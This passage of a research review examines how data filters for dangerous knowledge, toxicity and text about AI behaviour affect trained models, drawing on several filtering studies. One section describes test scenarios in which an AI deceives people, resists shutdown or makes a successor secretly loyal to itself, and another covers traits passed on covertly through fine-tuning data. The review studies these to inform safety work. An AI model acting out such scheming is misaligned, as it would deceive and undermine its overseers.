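The blocklist's 98% recall does not show what share of target documents it would catch among web pages in general. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on scientific papers and on versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. For the larger test, they added web pages labelled by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The published percentages imply that the blocklist missed about 194 target documents in each test, so it missed none of the thousand or so target web pages. It could hardly have missed any, because the researchers had taken those pages from documents that the blocklist had already flagged.

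The same labels allow a rough estimate of how common target documents are. Llama placed 11% of about 75,000 flagged web documents in the target class. The blocklist removed 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main phase, or about 35 million. If 11% of those were also in the target class, the blocklist removed about 4 million target documents and 31 million others. The target class would then make up roughly 1% of the pool.

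If recall on the web were also 98%, about 80,000 target documents would have stayed in the training data. The models still did no better than guessing when the researchers scored each answer on its own. Tens of thousands of missed documents may therefore be tolerable in a pool of this size, at least for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and this test. But this assumes a recall figure that nobody has measured on the web. It also depends on Llama's labels, and many of the pages Llama labeled dangerous may have had little to do with the questions.

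### A better score and a worse filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six scorers before choosing one to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The six included a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, a much larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) prompted with written rules, fastText, and a search for listed names. Another scorer compared two language models and flagged a document if the one specialised in harmful text predicted it much better than the other.

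The scorers were tested on documents written by language models because no labelled web pages were available. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The prompted scorer had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned scorer at 0.94. The name search was left out of this test because it is meant to catch only some of the harmful text.

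Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. Only three filters were used in training runs: the fine-tuned scorer alone, the fine-tuned scorer in parallel with the name search, and the fine-tuned scorer followed by the prompted scorer. Adding the name search made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted scorer, which had the highest F1, made the filter worse than the fine-tuned scorer alone, and the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly.

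Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A forum thread or a scanned manual is very different from a language model's answer to an exam question, so scoring 0.96 rather than 0.94 on such answers is little reason to expect better results on the thread. The filter's design is another possible explanation. If the prompted scorer only re-examined documents that the fine-tuned one had flagged, it could remove false alarms but could not find missed documents. At a given cutoff, recall could only fall, however accurate the prompted scorer was.

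The rise in the harmful-knowledge score is probably noise, since removing dangerous text is unlikely to teach a model about it. The lack of a reduction is harder to attribute to noise. A prompted language model matched the labels best, but the filter that used it did not give the best result. DCLM found the same pattern with AskLLM, which agreed best with people. But the developers never trained a model using the prompted scorer alone, so this is stronger evidence against the synthetic test than against the scorer.

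Filtering with the fine-tuned scorer alone lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Each accuracy has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the 95% range for the reduction is about 22% to 44%. The filter clearly worked, but this range is too wide for a training run like this to distinguish two scorers with similar recall. The developers found no significant loss on their tests of general knowledge, natural science, prose, code or mathematics.

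### Experiments that vary the scorer

Rathi and Radford ran the controlled experiment that DCLM lacked, varying the scorer's accuracy while keeping the labels the same. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at related subjects such as biology.

They also filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a page about baking has one paragraph on treating burns, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, but a token filter can exclude just that paragraph. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them in the context with a placeholder.

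The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. They identified 600 features connected with medicine and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. The labels were noisy, but a small scorer trained on them could process the training data with far less computation than the autoencoder.

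The main comparison used six scorers with F1s between 0.81 and 0.89 on held-out web text. Each scorer's cutoff was set so that it flagged exactly 20% of tokens, and models of up to 521 million parameters were trained on each filtered dataset. More accurate scorers generally made better filters, in that the resulting models were worse at predicting medical text than other models that predicted the remaining text equally well.

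This is good evidence that accuracy matters when the labels and the share removed are fixed, but the experiment was small, with six scorers and no benchmark questions. It is also partly circular, because the researchers used the same labelling method to remove irrelevant tokens from the medical test text. A scorer that reproduced the method's mistakes would get some credit for them. Medicine is also common in their training data, whereas dangerous knowledge may make up a fraction of a percent of the web.

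In another experiment, they took their best scorer and flipped its decisions at random. It agreed with the labels on 89% of tokens. If a fraction r of its decisions are flipped, a decision is now correct if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed. The error rate is therefore

$$e = 1 - 0.89(1-r) - 0.11r$$

With no decisions flipped, the error rate is 11%. Flipping 5% of them raises it to 14.9%. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases above 11% made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less once the error rate was high.

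The flips let medical tokens through, but they also remove useful ones. They are random, whereas a real scorer might miss an entire kind of text, such as slang descriptions of symptoms. The experiment can't show whether random or systematic errors would do more harm.

Weaker labels did surprisingly little harm. When the researchers gave every token the label of its sentence or whole document, the resulting scorers were only slightly worse at token filtering. Language models trained using those scorers were also only slightly worse by the same measure, though the gap grew with scale. In a separate test, a larger scorer trained on the output of a weaker one was better than the weaker one at labelling tokens, but not documents. That test measured only the scorers, not language models trained on their selections.

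### When the less accurate scorer removes more

A higher F1 doesn't help if it measures the wrong task. Rathi and Radford's document scorer had an F1 of 0.94 on its own labels, compared with 0.89 for the token scorer, but token filtering worked much better. With the stricter token filter, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

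The document scorer could label documents correctly and still leave a lot of medical text in the data. About 77% of documents contained at least some medical tokens, but the scorer flagged only 18% as medical. On average, half the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical, so the filter also removed a lot of harmless text.

Document recall can therefore overstate how much dangerous text a filter removes. Suppose a tenth of the target text sits in short passages within otherwise harmless documents, which don't count as target documents. A scorer that caught every target document would have 100% recall but would remove only 90% of the target text. Recall should use the unit that matters for learning, which is probably closer to a passage than to a document.

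### Does the last percentage point of recall matter?

A simple calculation suggests why small errors might do so much damage to a good filter. Suppose that a model's reducible loss on dangerous text (the part that more training data could remove) falls as a power of the number of target documents it has seen. With N target documents in the pool and recall R, that gives

$$L \propto \big((1-R)N\big)^{-b}$$

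where b is a positive constant. Each tenfold cut in missed documents then raises the loss by the same factor. Going from 90% to 99% recall achieves as much as going from no filter to 90%, even though it removes only a tenth as many documents. Recall would have no threshold above which the rest stopped mattering. Instead, equal gains in recall would matter more and more as recall approached 100%.

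Rathi and Radford's experiments with flipped labels and late filtering both fit this pattern. When they left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became roughly ten times less effective, measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to match the result. The delay let through at least 40% of the medical text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low recall from any special importance of early training.

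Individual facts could respond differently to recall, with something closer to a threshold. If a fact appears in k documents and the scorer catches each one independently with probability R (its recall), the chance that every copy is removed is Rᵏ. For a fact in ten documents, this is 35% at 90% recall and 90% at 99% recall. For a fact in a hundred documents, it is 0.003% at 90% recall and 37% at 99%. As recall rises, rare facts disappear first, while common ones are likely to remain until recall is very high. This calculation is pessimistic about removal, because a model may need to see a fact several times to learn it.

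In practice, a scorer's misses are seldom independent. If a scorer trained on scientific papers misses dangerous content in lecture transcripts, ten transcripts that explain the same technique may all stay in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles when training their classifier, partly to prevent this. A developer should therefore measure recall for each format and language as well as for the whole test set.

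Missed text may also affect a model more than its length suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents containing only scattered bits of French, and it still learned some basic French. They also cite evidence that tokens within one document can differ a lot in their influence. Neither finding shows that the documents a safety scorer misses are unusually informative. To test that, researchers could add known numbers of target documents back to a filtered corpus, using a random sample in one run and only documents that a real scorer had missed in another. If the missed documents had a larger effect than the random sample, the number of missed documents alone would understate the risk.

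A developer who can't build a more accurate scorer can lower the cutoff and remove more text, which raises recall but also discards more useful data. Rathi and Radford found that this brought larger models closer to the desired combination of poor prediction on medical text and good prediction on general text, though it made every model somewhat worse on general text.

Another option is to make missed documents less harmful. The method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) lets labelled target text update only a chosen part of a network. The paper identified imperfect labels as a limit on data filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a later variant that confines the unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters, which developers can disable after training. Even unlabelled target documents mostly changed those parameters. In the paper's experiments, this kind of method removed knowledge better than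 filtering when some labels were wrong, so it may depend less on a scorer's recall.

### What a model can learn from permitted text

Even perfect recall wouldn't guarantee ignorance, because a model might work out some of the missing knowledge from text that stays in. The power law can include this by adding a constant m, the number of target documents that the permitted text is worth:

$$L \propto \big((1-R)N + m\big)^{-b}$$

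Suppose N is 500,000 and m is 20,000. At 90% recall, the model in effect learns from 70,000 target documents, and at 99% from 25,000. Raising recall to 99.9% lowers this only to 20,500. Past some point, a better scorer hardly helps. To reduce the number much further, the developer would have to widen the target class to include related subjects, which would also remove more useful knowledge.

Nobody seems to have measured m for dangerous knowledge, but results from O'Brien and colleagues give some clues. Their filtered models scored 34% to 37% when the prompt included the answer options, well above guessing, and about 25% when it didn't. Knowledge of general biology may have helped the models rule out wrong options without being enough to produce the right answer. Test-taking tricks could also explain part of the difference, though the researchers excluded 405 questions that three other models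 could answer from the options alone.

Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored near chance on two medical exams, although they had learned plenty of biology. At these sizes, the permitted text did not visibly make up for the missing text on the harder tests. This is limited reassurance, because even the unfiltered models in both studies were weak at the target subject and filtering had little knowledge to remove.

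Larger models might be better at filling the gaps that filtering leaves in their knowledge. Filtering became more effective with scale in Rathi and Radford's experiments, which went up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from a handful of missed examples. The largest filtered models discussed here, at 6.9 billion parameters, are too small to show whether the trend will continue or reverse.

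A model can also get the knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers from the target class and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A scorer's recall over the pretraining data doesn't affect what a search tool or a user later gives the model, so developers need separate safeguards.

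## Scorers for toxicity and for text about AI behaviour

Developers also filter pretraining text to change how a model behaves, such as making it less likely to insult people. The label is less directly related to this goal than it is to the goal of removing dangerous knowledge. A page of insults is easy to recognise, but removing it may not make the model behave better. Most models also get further training after pretraining, which can shrink or even reverse a filter's effect.

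### Removing toxic pages

Many toxicity experiments use Perspective API, a scorer that Jigsaw trained on labelled online comments. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for the probability that people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents whose toxicity scores were above a cutoff. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt. The last three columns give the chance that at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

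| Filter | Documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Removes scores above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Removes scores above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Removes scores above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Filters the model's output instead | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Filtering the output worked better than any of the training filters. The unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, and a second classifier picked one it rated harmless.

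The strictest training filter also raised the model's loss to about that of an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters, and lowered its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. The filter is partly meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but this also makes the model less useful for detecting such text. A toxicity classifier built on the model's internal activations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 without the filter.

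Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the output, so a model could have done well by avoiding harmless text that Perspective tends to flag. They therefore asked people to rate the continuations. Average human toxicity ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores, which is good evidence that the models became less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, people judged most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30% contained the word "gay".

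This can happen even if the scorer's error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic outputs and 0.5% of harmless ones. If 5% of outputs are toxic, about 90% of the flagged outputs are toxic. If filtering lowers the toxic share of all outputs to 0.2%, only about 27% of the flagged outputs are toxic. Past that point, a lower score mostly means the model is writing less of the harmless text that the scorer flags.

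### Losses on text by and about minorities

Filtering raised the model's loss more on text by or about some groups than others. Without a filter, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but filtering raised its loss more on the sentences about women. Of the ethnic groups in the test, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White-aligned English (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Perspective flags tweets in African American English more often, so these errors are systematic, and a single accuracy figure does not show them.

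A small increase in loss can also conceal a large loss of coverage. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for filters on a model's output. If the filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With a filter that blocked 99% of the texts about some group, the model would therefore hardly ever write about that group, but the loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by at most ln(100)/100, or only about 0.05.

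The study filtered the training data with one scorer at three cutoffs, so it shows the effect of removing more text. It can't show whether a more accurate scorer would have harmed the model less.

### A word list against a trained scorer

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) provides a somewhat closer test of accuracy. The researchers trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently selected text. They filtered with Perspective, with a word list that removes any document containing a listed obscenity, and with an inverse filter that removes the *least* toxic documents. The results for C4 are changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

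| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective, above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective, above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective, above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | – |
| Inverse filter | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of the task before testing recognition and question answering, so the drops in score persisted after some later training. Having less text may explain part of the drop in question answering. But the inverse filter also removed text and the score rose, so the choice of which documents to remove seems to matter.

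Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work that found Perspective far more accurate than rule-based filters. A fair comparison with the word list requires both filters to remove the same amount of text. A straight line between the neighbouring Perspective results suggests that if Perspective had kept 79% of the text, as the word list did, it would have cut toxic output by about 32%, compared with the word list's 26%. On the Pile, a collection that includes books and academic papers, the same calculation gives 29% for Perspective and 28% for the word list, so the scorer reported to be more accurate had little advantage there. Perspective also graded the output, which favoured it, and Longpre and colleagues don't measure either filter's accuracy on the documents it removed.

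Quality filters may also affect toxicity. When the researchers removed low-quality text from C4, toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. Books may explain the increase, because they scored high on both quality and toxicity. But toxic output also rose, by 10%, when the researchers removed the highest-quality text, so the unfiltered model's toxicity may have been low by chance.

### Toxic text and later training

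A developer who plans to correct a model after pretraining needs to know how it behaves afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, with two training runs at each level.

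They then tried several corrections, including direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text, without changing the weights. They used Perspective to score the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and measured side effects by the loss on ordinary web text.

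| 4chan share | Correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After DPO it was much less toxic, with almost the same loss. Steering at the same strength did more damage to the 4chan model, so the steering results need to be compared at similar loss. On that basis, the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on one set of prompts and about equal on the other. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave it only a small advantage (37.6 against 39.3 on the ToxiGen prompts). With steering, the benefit was largest at 10% 4chan data and shrank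 beyond that.

Li and colleagues think the reason lies in how a network stores concepts. It represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here v is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. If toxicity overlaps heavily with informal speech, steering away from toxicity also damages informal speech. In a toy network, a rare concept was more entangled than common ones, and it became less entangled as the researchers added examples. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point better in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model.

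These experiments used no scorer, since the researchers chose toxic text by its source. They also don't show that a scorer's misses are helpful. Welbl and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which 0.6% of documents in C4 and 4.3% in GPT-2's training text scored at least 0.5 for toxicity. A filter on C4 that missed half of them would leave 0.3%, far below the smallest dose of 4chan tested. For a pool like GPT-2's, the relevant comparison is between no 4chan text and 5%, which lowered toxicity after DPO from 38.9 to 33.9 on the ToxiGen prompts. Filtering such a pool perfectly could therefore plausibly make later correction harder.

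Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported a related result in *Safety Pretraining*. They had GPT-4o-mini rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, trained an embedding-based scorer on those ratings, and combined it with a prompted language model by taking the higher of the two scores. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. They mainly measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests.

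Compliance was 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 43.8% for the one trained only on pages that scored 0. When the researchers added mildly unsafe pages rewritten with context about the harm, compliance fell to 33.6%. Examples of refusals made from the most harmful pages lowered it to 25.1%, and explanations of why the content was harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

Maini and colleagues explain the rise to 43.8% by saying that a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The scorer's mistakes are another possible cause. The combined scorer favoured recall and gave too many harmless pages a score above 0, so the safest set may have lost sober writing on sensitive subjects as well as harmful text. One candidate language model, which they found too strict, gave a page about motorised sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".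 A more accurate scorer would help if false alarms caused the rise, but not if the model has to be trained on some unsafe text. The researchers compared several scorers on held-out labels but used only the combined one in these training runs, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the five-point rise could also be chance variation between runs.

### Stories and discussions of misbehaving AI

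Web text includes a lot of science fiction and safety research in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on this text might imitate those systems when asked to act as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text and another 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text.

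To remove text about AI, the researchers used a two-stage blocklist covering general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of documents in the main phase and 7.9% in the second, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace them. In separate runs, they left the web text unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

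Their test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

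| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples to unfiltered text helped far more. It isn't clear that the filter worked by removing bad examples, because the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, and adding billions of tokens about badly behaved AI made no difference on the textbook questions. Each model seems to have been trained only once, and the error bars cover only variation between prompt wordings.

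The paper's main text reports the share of documents the blocklist flagged but not its precision or recall. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist for dangerous biology had a precision of only 44%, so a list that flags 9% of web text may well remove many unrelated pages. The experiments compare filtering with one blocklist to no filtering, and don't vary the blocklist's accuracy.

Many of the useful synthetic documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Even a scorer that identified discussion of AI deception perfectly would discard some of them. Favourable portrayals of AI also differed in how much they helped. In a smaller comparison, stories with kind and reliable AI characters helped much less than documents about the high-stakes situations in the test. Those documents may have helped more because they were closer to the test questions, in which case the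 9% figure partly reflects that similarity.

Tice and colleagues then trained all the models on the same instruction examples and preference pairs, which changed their ranking. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI, which had been the worst before this training, now did better than the unfiltered one. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would have ranked those two models in the wrong order.

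The timing of a document also mattered. After later training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, and 13.2% of the time when they spread the examples throughout. A scorer that gives each document one fixed number can't account for when the model sees it.

All these figures come from two-option questions put to fairly small models. They measure what a model chooses in a short scenario, which may differ from what a capable model would do in a long task with real tools.

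### A trait that leaves no sign in the text

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. A teacher model, told for instance that it is obsessed with cats, writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Later researchers found it in Gemma-3-4B. A scorer could match human labels on every one of these documents and still miss the trait, because people would see only numbers. But the effect appeared in fine-tuning on one model's output, which is very different from pretraining on a mixed web crawl.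 The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, there is less reason to expect the effect in pretraining, which updates all the weights.

### The missing experiment

Whether safety scorers show the mismatch DCLM found between agreement and model quality depends on what they are meant to remove. For dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford's small experiment is evidence against a mismatch. For toxicity, a mismatch is plausible but unproven. Training only on the safest text made a model easier to misuse, and including some toxic text made later correction work better, so a scorer that agrees perfectly with the toxicity label may not produce the best model. The only comparison between toxicity scorers, Perspective against a word list, is too rough to settle the question. None of these experiments tests whether more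 accurate scorers for text about AI behaviour lead to better results.

An experiment on toxicity could start with one good scorer, its accuracy measured on human-labelled pages from the pool to be filtered. The researchers would set its cutoff to remove 5% of the text, then make three worse versions by putting back 10%, 30% or 50% of the removed documents and removing random ones instead. These versions would remove the same amount of text but miss more of the toxic text. A fifth version would miss as much as the 30% version, but only in one kind of text, such as fiction. A sixth scorer would use a different definition of toxicity, for example one that covers abuse aimed at a reader but not abuse quoted in a news report. The controls would be an unfiltered set and one with a random 5% removed.

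The researchers would train three models on each of the eight sets, using the same number of tokens for every model, and test their behaviour before and after identical later training. They would also repeat the tests after unrelated fine-tuning, as Maini and colleagues did. People, or a scorer not used in the filtering, should grade the output. The one-billion-parameter runs by Li and colleagues took at most 192 H100 hours each. At that rate, the 24 runs would take at most about 4,600 hours, less than a quarter of the roughly 20,000 that Tice and colleagues used for a single model.

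Models that small may be unsuitable for questions about AI behaviour. Text seen late in pretraining changed the models more, so researchers could instead continue pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model that Tice and colleagues trained without most text about AI, using a billion tokens enriched with the AI-related documents that each scorer misses. Each run would take roughly 36 H100 hours, judging by the compute used for the original training. This method would probably exaggerate the effect of missed documents, because the model would see them late.

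If behaviour after later training improved steadily with scorer accuracy, developers could reasonably use held-out accuracy to choose between safety scorers with the same labels. If greater accuracy improved behaviour only before later training, developers would have to run the full training process with every candidate filter. If the scorer with the different label did best despite agreeing less with the original labels, developers should improve the label before trying to reproduce it more accurately.
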